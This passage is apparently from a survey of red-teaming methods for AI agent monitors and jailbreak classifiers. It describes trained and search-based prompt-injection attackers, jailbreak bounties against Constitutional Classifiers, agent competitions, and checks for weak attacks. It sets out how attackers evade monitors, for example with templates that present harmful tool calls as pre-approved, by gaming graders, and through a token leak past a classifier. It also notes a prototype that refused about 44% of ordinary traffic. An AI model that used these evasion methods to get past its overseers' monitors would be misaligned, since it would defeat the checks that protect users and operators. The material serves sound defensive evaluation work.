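According to *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker then tends to write ever closer copies of the few injections that worked, and stops exploring before it has found a method that works widely. *PISmith* adds a bonus for variety, which applies when the attacker's output becomes too uniform and grows as successes get rarer. It also multiplies the weight of rare successes, by as much as five in the paper's example. Against an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the standard algorithm succeeded in 5% of single attempts, averaged over 13 benchmarks.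 The extra weight alone raised this to 9%, the bonus alone to 57%, and both together to 87%. Both remedies help only if the attacker occasionally succeeds, which may be why PISmith failed in most of the *RAISED* tests.

Training on a wider range of tasks can also help an attacker that has stopped improving. After training only on AgentDojo's office tasks, PISmith succeeded against GPT-5-nano within ten attempts in 38% of AgentDojo cases. When Yin and colleagues added software-development tasks from *AgentDyn* to the training, the success rate rose to 75%. The 38% result had overstated the model's robustness because the attacker's training was too narrow.

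The reward must also be something that the attacker in the threat model could observe. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trains its attacker on two signals, whether the injected action happened and whether the agent also finished the user's task. A thief could observe the first, but would need a private copy of the system to observe the second. (A vendor testing its own product has both signals.)

**Search** needs queries and a capable language model, but no training. In Nasr and colleagues' version, Gemini-2.5 Pro reads a selection of earlier attempts with their results and writes eight new ones. A separate model grades each result from 1 to 10, because a search guided only by success or failure would be little better than random guessing. The program groups the attempts by length and by how unusual they are, and keeps the best in each group so that one early favourite doesn't crowd out the rest.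 Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 of the 800 attempts allowed. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several parallel searches would use the remaining attempts better than one long search, and they doubt that the exact choice of search algorithm matters much.

*AutoRISE* (2026) searches over programs that generate attacks, in this case jailbreaks, instead of over individual attacks. A coding agent edits the program and keeps or reverses each edit depending on the score. The agent also receives each technique's success rate and the graders' reasons to help it decide what to change next.

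Search has to start again for every scenario, while a trained attacker can write injections for new scenarios immediately. Yin and colleagues report that PISmith needed fewer total queries than the three search methods they tried, which averaged success rates of 11% to 21% against the same defense. Search can do better in other settings, as Nasr and colleagues' search reached 96% against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign on different tasks. A tester with a few dozen scenarios and access to a strong model can reasonably start with search, then train an attacker if the search stalls or the number of scenarios grows.

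### The Adaptive Adversaries benchmark

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from running such a loop. The benchmark has 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model decides whether a conference should accept a paper whose review scores are too low, and the attacker writes the authors' rebuttal. In another, the defender is a coding assistant that has a previous user's password in its context. Several of the roles, such as approving expenses or assessing vendors, resemble the work of a learned monitor. The defender has no tools, and ordinary code checks its answer.

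A battle lasts up to 15 rounds and ends at the first successful attack. The attacker sees its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring code, while the defender starts each round without that history. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, each served as both attacker and defender. There were five battles for every scenario and pair of models, or 945 in total. The table gives the cumulative attack success rate against each defender after a given number of rounds.

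| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing, and the rates were still rising at round 15. (Jain and colleagues give slightly higher final rates, 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for the conference ICML.)

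Opus and Gemini have opposite weaknesses that don't show up in the averages. In a larger follow-up, attackers got the password from Opus in 30 of 60 battles, but from Gemini in only 3. They persuaded Gemini to accept the paper in 26 of 60 battles, but never persuaded Opus. A company choosing between the two models would learn more from the scenario closest to its own work than from the overall rate.

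**Attack history.** Fifteen rounds give the attacker more tries as well as more information. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with attackers that could see their history and attackers that could not, allowing both 15 attempts. The attackers with history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the attacker had repaired the faulty code that the defender was supposed to reject. The result is still strong evidence that attackers learned from their failures. It also depended on the attacker, since Opus won 11 of the 13.

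**Defender memory.** In a separate experiment, an Opus attacker succeeded in 31 of 54 battles (57.4%) when the defender had no memory of earlier rounds, and in 17 of 54 (31.5%) when it remembered them. Nearly all of the difference came from the scenario in which the defender extracts action items from meeting notes, where successes fell from 13 of 18 to 1. In the password scenario, they fell only from 13 to 11. Memory probably helps when repeated attempts look suspicious together, as a series of emails about new bank details would.

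In the same experiment, the attacker's success also depended heavily on its instructions. Jain and colleagues wrote instructions for attacking a defender with memory, but the attacker given them won only 8 of 54 battles (14.8%) against such a defender, fewer than the attacker whose instructions assumed no memory. The low win rate is therefore due more to the new instructions than to the defender.

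**Pooling attackers.** Jain and colleagues report that the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, in three times as many battles. This comparison overstates the benefit of variety. They merged only exact duplicates and found none, so the pooled totals are the sum of the three attackers' successes. Running the best attacker for three times as many battles might have found even more.

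The number of scenarios broken is a better measure. The best single attacker broke 7 scenarios against Opus, 8 against GPT-5.4 and 9 against Gemini. Pooling all three attackers left the count against Opus at 7, but raised it to 9 against GPT-5.4 and 12 against Gemini. Pooling helps because one attacker can break scenarios that another misses. GPT-5.4 was the weakest attacker overall, but it won 8 of 15 battles in a scenario about a merchant in a game, where Opus won none.

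Jain and colleagues also added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to trust the main part of a document over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the Opus attacker's successes fell from 110 of 270 battles to 70. They fell from 13 to 0 in the paper-acceptance scenario but stayed at 18 in the password scenario.

The last experiment tested whether saved attacks can replace a live attacker. Jain and colleagues replayed the input sequences from 62 successful battles three times against each of the three models. The saved attacks worked in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 44 of 372 (11.8%) against the other two. Transfer also depended on direction, with attacks found against GPT-5.4 beating Gemini in 26 of 36 trials but attacks found against Gemini beating GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

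Saved attacks are therefore useful for checking whether an update has fixed a known weakness, if the tester sends each one several times, since about a third of the trials failed even against the original model. They are a poor way to judge a different product, because a monitor that stops nearly all the attacks that beat a competitor may be no more robust than that competitor.

Live attacks of this kind are affordable. The 945 battles took about 26,000 model calls and averaged under seven minutes each.

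### Attacker models that refuse

Commercial language models are trained to decline harmful requests, and they may treat a request to write an attack as harmful. Jain and colleagues note that this limits what their benchmark can discover. If the attacking model declines on 30 of its 50 turns, the tester has measured only 20 attempts. Testers should report refusals separately, because counting them as failed attacks would overstate the monitor's performance.

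Nasr and colleagues avoided refusals in their reinforcement learning experiments by using a model without safety training. Other testers can use an open model, although it may be less capable. How much refusals matter probably depends on the task. In Nasr and colleagues' search, a commercial model wrote many injections, probably because most looked harmless. Models are more likely to refuse requests for help with weapons, which testers of jailbreak defenses need to make.

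### Published attacks become fixed tests

Once an attack is public, defenders can train on it, and a low success rate for that attack is then only weak evidence that a monitor is robust. Tramèr and colleagues asked readers not to copy their attacks as templates for this reason, and Nasr and colleagues say that defenders should not treat the automated attacks in their paper as a target.

A tester can publish the procedure for building an attack and rerun it against every new version of the monitor. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does this for its own defense, training a separate attacker against the undefended model and each defended version, then letting each attacker make eight attempts on 108 cases it hasn't seen. This is much better than replaying old injections, but all the attackers take their examples from the same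 16 handwritten patterns, so a defense that happens to be strong against those patterns could look better than it is.

A procedure for building attacks can also become a fixed test if defenders train against the attacker it produces. Yin and colleagues suggest that PISmith could help build defenses as well as test them. Anyone who uses it to build a defense will need a different attacker to evaluate that defense.

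## Human attackers, bounties and outside testers

Attackers can also be people. Programs make more attempts, but people can guess how a monitor works and change their whole approach when the guess is wrong. Developers recruit human attackers through open competitions and through bounties, which pay for successful attacks. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

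### A crowd against a search program

Alongside their automated attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, each combining a user task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Participants typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned at once whether the attack had worked. They beat every challenge, although they didn't know which model they were attacking or that it might have a defense.

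The crowd and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The 100% is the crowd's combined result, however, not the success rate of a typical attacker. If each of 200 people had an independent 3% chance of beating a scenario, at least one would succeed with probability

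1 − 0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, about two more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search also had only one run per scenario, which Nasr and colleagues consider a disadvantage.

A vendor whose monitor guards thousands of mailboxes faces something like a crowd of attackers. A lone thief writing to the invoice company is more like a single participant, and probably not the most skilled one.

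The share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defense in such a competition. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, and the rate was higher with PromptGuard for five of the six models. This is probably because the scoring rewarded short injections, so people who had found a working attack kept submitting shorter versions of it. The detector itself is very unlikely to have helped them. With MELON, the rate fell for five of the six models, and the largest drop was from 11.1% to 0.4%. MELON seems to have made attacks harder for people who didn't know it was there, although they still produced 69 successful injections against it.

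### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

Anthropic has tested one family of learned monitors, its Constitutional Classifiers, against human attackers in several rounds. The classifiers screen users' messages to Claude and Claude's replies, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They guard a chatbot against its own users, so the results don't carry over directly to agents that read strangers' emails. But the repeated tests show how much a result depends on who attacks and under what rules.

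For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a private bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises such programs. Attackers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. The researchers argue that universal jailbreaks are the most dangerous kind because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to cause harm. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part over two months. Participants received a description of the system's architecture and ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten.

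None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, though nine had answers to more than six. Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs and participants' self-reported hours, which may have made it too high.

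The prototype was also far too strict for normal use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. Many of the best reports exploited the grading more than the monitor, for example by getting the model to write a very long answer that happened to match enough items on the grader's checklist. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a fault in the surrounding software that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it as a failure of the classifiers, which is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system was at fault.

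The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, because a method that answered some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Requiring a universal jailbreak makes sense for weapons if a plan fails when several steps are missing. It would be the wrong goal for the invoice assistant, where a single fraudulent payment is a loss.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic judged borderline universal. The four shared $55,000.

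Participants in the public challenge found in a week what those in the private bounty had not found in two months, with a similar number of hours. The reason isn't clear, because several things changed at once. The public challenge was open to anyone and had fewer questions, all on one subject. Its participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while most participants in the private bounty got one retry after learning which answers had passed. The public version was probably also less strict than the prototype.

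### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, retested a version of the 2025 design and then tested three replacements. The 2025 design evaluated the model's answer without the request, so attackers could ask for answers in a disguised form that looked harmless on its own. The "exchange" classifier evaluates both together. The two-stage system adds a classifier that uses less compute and selects which exchanges go to the more compute-intensive one. The production system uses the model's internal activations for that first check. The table counts attacks that got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

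| System | Attempts | Attacks that answered more than five of eight questions | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so this time the robustness did not come from refusing nearly everything. The evidence that it is more robust than the 2025 design is good but not conclusive. At the 2025 design's rate of 13 successes in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 successes on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The test can't distinguish the production system from the two-stage system, whose rate predicts 1.7 successes. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues added practice questions and larger rewards to the bounty before testing these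 last two systems, so the later attackers were probably better equipped.

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that expert attackers working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result alone therefore makes the system look stronger than it was.

The total number of hours can also mislead, because it includes time spent by people with little chance of success. The production system withstood about 1,736 hours of attack, but the four universal jailbreaks for the 2025 design took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' own estimates. A skilled attacker may therefore need less than a week.

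### A competition for attacks on agents

The company Gray Swan runs public competitions for attacks on agents, including the one reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition, which Gray Swan organised with AI companies and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered tool use, coding and operating a computer through its screen.

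In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide the action. In one, the attacker had to get an assistant checking for urgent emails to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Code usually checked the action, and a language model graded the concealment. The attacker saw the whole earlier conversation and knew the exact target tool call, which is more than most real attackers would know.

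Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. The results look much worse by scenario, since participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini in all 37.

A few skilled people had a large influence on these results. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked in several scenarios with minimal changes, and four of them each came from a single participant. The most widely applicable template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If its inventor hadn't entered, several models might have looked more robust.

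The competition didn't measure the value of a monitor because the targets were models without separate monitors. Most of them also had their reasoning mode turned off. A vendor could reuse the design to test a monitor by running each scenario with and without it. As in Jain and colleagues' benchmark, saved attacks transferred much better in one direction than in the other. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus, while those that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

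### Designing a bounty

The four exercises gave their attackers quite different conditions:

| Exercise | Money | Length | What attackers knew | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues' competition | $20,000 in prizes | Not stated | The task, but not the model or the defense | The agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the result |
| Anthropic's private bounty | $95,000 paid | Two months | The system's architecture | Usually one retry after learning which answers passed |
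| Anthropic's public challenge | $55,000 paid | Seven days | The published method | An automatic grade |
| Dziemian and colleagues' competition | $40,000 in prizes | Three weeks | The conversation and the target action, but not the model's name | The agent's response, then a verdict on request |

Testers' skill probably matters more than their number. Adding a hundred beginners increases the reported hours of testing but may not produce a single new attack. An organiser can select people by their record, as Anthropic did for the private bounty, or open the exercise to everyone and hope that someone skilled enough enters. The public challenge supports open entry, but there is also a case for hiring specialists, since experts beat the two-stage system.

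Pay affects what people look for as well as how hard they look. Nasr and colleagues offered $200 for the shortest successful injection in each challenge, which encouraged people to try new ideas but also to shorten attacks that already worked. Sharma and colleagues paid for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model, and acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. The later bounties paid up to $35,000, with 5% extra for each answer that reached three quarters of the detail. They paid less than before for attacks that answered only a few questions, which doesn't suit an organiser who wants to know about partial failures.

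Kerckhoffs' principle applies here too, so the attackers should know how the defense works. Nasr and colleagues recommend this for company exercises, although they didn't tell their own participants. Feedback needs more care, because detailed feedback helps attackers find weaknesses faster but can make a monitor look easier to beat than it would be for an outsider who sees only the final outcome.

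For the invoice assistant, the vendor could set up a simulated mailbox and bank and publish the monitor's design. Participants could see the monitor's decisions while they practise, but in scored attempts they would see only whether the money arrived. The vendor would pay for each distinct weakness instead of each successful email, so that participants couldn't earn more by repeating an attack with a different supplier's name. It would also run the same scenarios without the monitor for comparison.

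Finally, participants need to be free to publish their findings, perhaps after a delay for the vendor to fix any flaws. Otherwise the vendor can announce only the exercises that went well. Even established evaluators commonly face restrictions. The nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the test, which disclosed both restrictions (METR, 2026).

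### Do time limits overstate security?

Critics of short exercises can point to the public challenge. If it had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that hundreds of people had failed to beat the system. Even a longer exercise can easily miss a weakness that exists. The challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If people found them at that constant rate, an exercise of 1,736 hours would find none with probability

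exp(−1736/3700) ≈ 63%

So a system no stronger than the one in the public challenge would probably get through an exercise as long as the production system's without being jailbroken. One jailbreak is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and an expert tests a system more thoroughly in an hour than a beginner does, but the calculation shows that a clean record of this length proves little.

Dziemian and colleagues provide more evidence for the critics. Successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas when the competition ended. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so part of the steady rise may come from small variations on the same attack. Real attackers also have no deadline and can save a good attack until it is most valuable.

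A time-limited exercise can also understate security. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no grader to confirm correct answers, and that the company could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the system during an attack. It left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week-long challenge. A vendor that relies on such measures should include them in the test, as it would account bans.

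A longer exercise doesn't help if the testers never see the system as the company uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of giving outsiders a finished model shortly before its release. Part of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place it runs its models, and a tester with access only to the model can't check that. Apollo, a group that studies deceptive behavior in AI models, had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about coverage holds regardless.

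### Evaluators inside the companies

METR had already tested agent monitors with this kind of access. In early 2026, one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic received a 26-page report, but only some METR staff received even a redacted copy (METR, 2026). METR published more detailed findings in May.

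On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a broader arrangement that gives a METR team employee-like access. The team will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

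The evaluators' work appears to cover monitors, though mostly by implication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that such evaluators would verify adherence to safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models and training. Agent monitoring is a safety practice, but checking that a monitor is running is different from trying to beat it, and Amodei did not commit to the kind of attack that METR carried out earlier in the year.

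METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, shows how much redaction can remove. It concerned how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not monitoring. It states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. A report on a monitor would have an additional reason for secrecy, since details of an unrepaired weakness would help attackers. Its readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgment without being able to check it.

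On 16 November, OpenAI announced assessment agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists monitoring systems as part of the assessments' scope, along with alignment and safeguards. The assessors work within an agreed scope and do not have general employee-like access. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

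The individual pilots cover less than the announcement's list of subjects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control. One of their four questions is whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, which bears directly on monitors that read a model's reasoning. Apollo may also explain publicly what limits its work had. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, not of the monitors that watch its models.

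In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but says they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before Anthropic announced its terms, raises a more basic objection about independence. Gyges argues that METR was not a meaningful check because it had too few staff, some of whom, by METR's own disclosure, had strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

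Anthropic's terms partly address this, since letting evaluators publish without a veto makes it harder to hide a bad result. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence a company's decisions. Gyges similarly objects that METR's only authority over Anthropic is what Anthropic grants and can later withdraw. If METR's evaluators beat a monitor, they can report it, but Anthropic still decides whether to keep relying on that monitor.

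## Telling a strong monitor from a weak attack

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that the monitor stopped good attacks or that the attacks were poor. If only 2 of 100 injected emails get money out of the invoice company, the monitor may have stopped the other 98, the assistant may have been going to ignore them anyway, or the attacker may have stopped a few attempts too early. The ASR is 2% in every case, so the tester needs other evidence to find the cause.

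Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare the evaluation of a defense to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty step, without showing that the theorem is false. Likewise, they argue, a reader can reject an evaluation by showing that the attack was too weak, without having to break the defense.

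### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make someone testing an image defense suspect that the attack is weak. Most of them rest on the idea that an attacker with more information or freedom should never do worse than a weaker attacker, because it can always ignore the advantage and use the weaker attack. The table gives a counterpart of each result for monitored agents.

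| Warning sign for image classifiers | Counterpart for monitored agents | Status of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats one that takes many steps | A fixed template beats an adaptive search | Established: researchers already report and discuss this |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | An attacker does worse after learning more about the monitor | Extrapolation |
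| An attack with no limit on distortion succeeds less than 100% of the time | The agent fails at the harmful task even with the monitor off and the user asking for it | Partly established: AgentDojo includes the direct request |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the attack missed | Rewriting the injection without feedback succeeds where a guided search failed | Extrapolation |
| A higher limit on distortion doesn't raise the success rate | Control over more of what the agent reads doesn't raise the success rate | Extrapolation |

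*AutoDojo* provides examples of the first two counterparts. On an undefended agent running Gemini-2.5-Flash, *AutoDojo* reports that the fixed template succeeded in 50.4% of cases and the adaptive search in only 34.7%. The search did worse because it had to return a new injection, even when one of its starting injections worked better. This rule isolates what adaptation adds, but a real attacker would keep whichever injection worked. In another experiment, the search's ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when it received PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure. The ASR fell because the search had started writing injections that passed the classifier but no longer worked on the agent, not because PIGuard had improved.

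For text, black-box attacks often beat white-box ones even without a defense. Hofer and colleagues succeeded in 45.2% of trials on Qwen3-4B with black-box search and in 24.1% with the gradient method GCG, which they found unstable with a reasonable amount of compute. A tester who relied on GCG would have underestimated the risk by almost half. This gap does not suggest that a defense was obscuring its gradients, as it would with an image classifier.

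The third sign has no exact counterpart for text, which has no agreed limit to remove. An image attacker without a limit can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck, so a success rate below 100% must come from a flaw in the attack. A direct request similarly removes the obstacles for an agent, though the model may still refuse it.

To check the fourth sign, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes to each of about a hundred images. That many agent runs would be far too expensive, but a tester can compare 200 guided attempts with 200 unguided ones. Jain and colleagues' attackers passed this kind of test, since they won only when they could see their earlier attempts.

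For the fifth sign, the tester could let the attacker choose where the injection goes. Debenedetti and colleagues found that injections near the end of a tool's response worked best, succeeding against GPT-4o up to 70% of the time on average. If the attacker does no better when it can choose the position, it is probably searching the possible positions poorly.

Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not catch every failure. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automated six checks for gradient attacks and found a fault that nobody had described before. Four popular attack libraries returned the last image they had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. An attack program that saves only its final email would have the same fault, so the tester should log and score every attempt. Pintor and colleagues add that a defense that triggers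 none of their checks may still fail against a better attack.

### Attacking with the monitor off

The most useful control is to attack the same agent in the same scenarios without the monitor. On an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attack succeeded in 0.8% of cases with PIGuard and 1.8% with no defense, a difference of four cases out of 389. Most of the apparent security therefore came from the model, not from PIGuard. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases with PIGuard and 52.4% without it.

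In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) started with even less informative cases. They took 40 from AgentDojo's office suite, and no attack succeeded in any configuration, because the agent's model was recent. They then generated new cases by varying properties of the attack, such as whether the injection is on the same topic as the user's request. Attacks in the new cases succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense and between 2.5% and 20% of the time with one, which showed, as the original cases could not, that some defenses helped and others didn't.

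A tester can run this control in two ways. The first is to repeat the whole search against the unmonitored agent, which shows how much the attacker could achieve without the monitor. The second is to send the unmonitored agent the injections written for the monitored one, which shows whether they were still persuasive after the search had disguised them from the monitor. If they fail there too, their failure against the monitored agent doesn't show that the monitor works.

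### Weakened monitors and planted flaws

An attack that works on an unprotected agent may still be unable to get past any monitor. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend deliberately weakening the defense. If it has an adjustable setting, the attack should succeed when the setting is wrong, and if it relies on randomness, the attack should succeed when the random choice is fixed. The invoice company's monitor withholds an email when its suspicion score reaches 0.3. The company could raise that threshold to 0.6 and then to 0.9, and the ASR should climb toward the rate with no monitor. If the ASR stays near zero at 0.9, something other than the monitor is probably stopping the attack.

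They also recommend trying any new attack on defenses already known to fail. For agents, Spotlighting is a good choice, since Nasr and colleagues beat it in 99% of scenarios. *AutoDojo*'s attack passes this check on GPT-4o-mini, where it succeeded against Spotlighting in 46.8% of cases. It fails the check on Claude Haiku 4.5, where it succeeded in 1.8%, so its Haiku results against other defenses are weak evidence of how well those defenses work.

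Zimmermann and colleagues go further and plant a flaw that the attack should find. They replace only the last layer of the image classifier. The new layer gives one label to images very close to the original and the other label to a few chosen images at the edge of the permitted range. Every test image then has at least one adversarial example, and the original evaluation's attack must find one at least 95% of the time.

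The attacks used in 11 of 13 published evaluations failed. One of them found an adversarial example only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to a bug in its code, fixed the bug, and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found an example every time and cut the real defense's accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

Defenses with a detector need two such tests. In one, the attack must find a planted image that the detector accepts, and in the other, a planted image that it rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test but shouldn't pass both. The attack on one published detector scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. A new attack that accounted for the detector reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

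Two flawed evaluations passed the planted-flaw test. In one, the attack was sound but the researchers had given it the wrong labels. In the other, the planted flaw was too easy to find, since even random search found it more than 75% of the time.

Applying this to an agent is an extrapolation, but a simple one. The vendor could copy the invoice monitor, change the copy so that it passes every email quoting an earlier message from the bookkeeper, and see whether the search finds the loophole. If unguided attempts find it more than rarely, the test is too easy. A search that misses it would probably miss a real weakness of the same kind. Finding it is weaker evidence about the search, because real weaknesses may be harder to find.

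### When to stop searching

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps once the attack seems to have finished. If the success rate rises, the first run was too short. Someone testing agents can record the success rate after 25, 50, 100 and 200 attempts and continue until it levels off.

Stopping an attack early can even reverse a comparison. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, allowing up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections succeeded in 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5, which made GPT-5.5 look safer. After adaptation, the rates were 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5.

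A flat curve can also mean that the search is stuck. PISmith's success rate against GPT-5-nano nearly doubled when its developers trained it on a wider range of tasks. The tester should therefore restart the search from different injections and try a different type of attack. *ANGLER* (2026) tested web agents with four attacks that change the page around the agent, such as pop-ups. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with them at most 5.4% of the time, but direct prompt injection achieved its goal against the same model 32.5% of the time. More attempts with pop-ups alone would probably not have revealed that weakness.

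### Can the agent do the harmful task?

An attack can fail because the agent is too weak to carry it out. Debenedetti and colleagues note that models which complete few of their users' tasks often fail at the attacker's task too, even when the injection works. In *ANGLER*, agents engaged with injected pop-ups 52.4% of the time, but the attacker's goal was achieved only 17.1% of the time. An evaluation should not credit the monitor when attacks fail this way.

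AgentDojo can give the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent achieves only half of the goals when asked directly, an attacker could reasonably hope for an ASR of about 50%, and an ASR of 10% is one fifth of that ceiling. The ceiling is approximate because a model may refuse a direct request to send money to a stranger but still pay a convincing false invoice. The tester should read the failed runs to see whether the agent refused or was unable to do the task.

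### The reproduction of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues' June 2026 study shows that a low attack success rate (ASR) can be hard to interpret. They tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. Its developers, Shi, He and colleagues, had reported in *Progent* (2025) that it cut the ASR on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and that three adaptive attacks raised the rate only marginally.

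Narisetty and colleagues used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write the rules, where Shi and colleagues had mostly used GPT-4o. They took the first eight user tasks in three of AgentDojo's suites, paired each with every attacker goal, and ran the study three times. The fixed attack was AgentDojo's standard template. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template that presented the harmful action as a routine, pre-approved step so that the model updating the rules would allow it.

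| Suite | No defense, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work ("workspace") | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack was meant to be stronger, yet its mean ASR was lower, which is the first warning sign in the list. An attacker who knows about Progent also has the standard template, and would use it on Slack and the disguised version in banking. Choosing the better attack for each suite gives a mean of 4.8%, higher than either attack achieved alone. Both means also come from few successes, 17 with the fixed attack and 13 with the adaptive one over all three runs.

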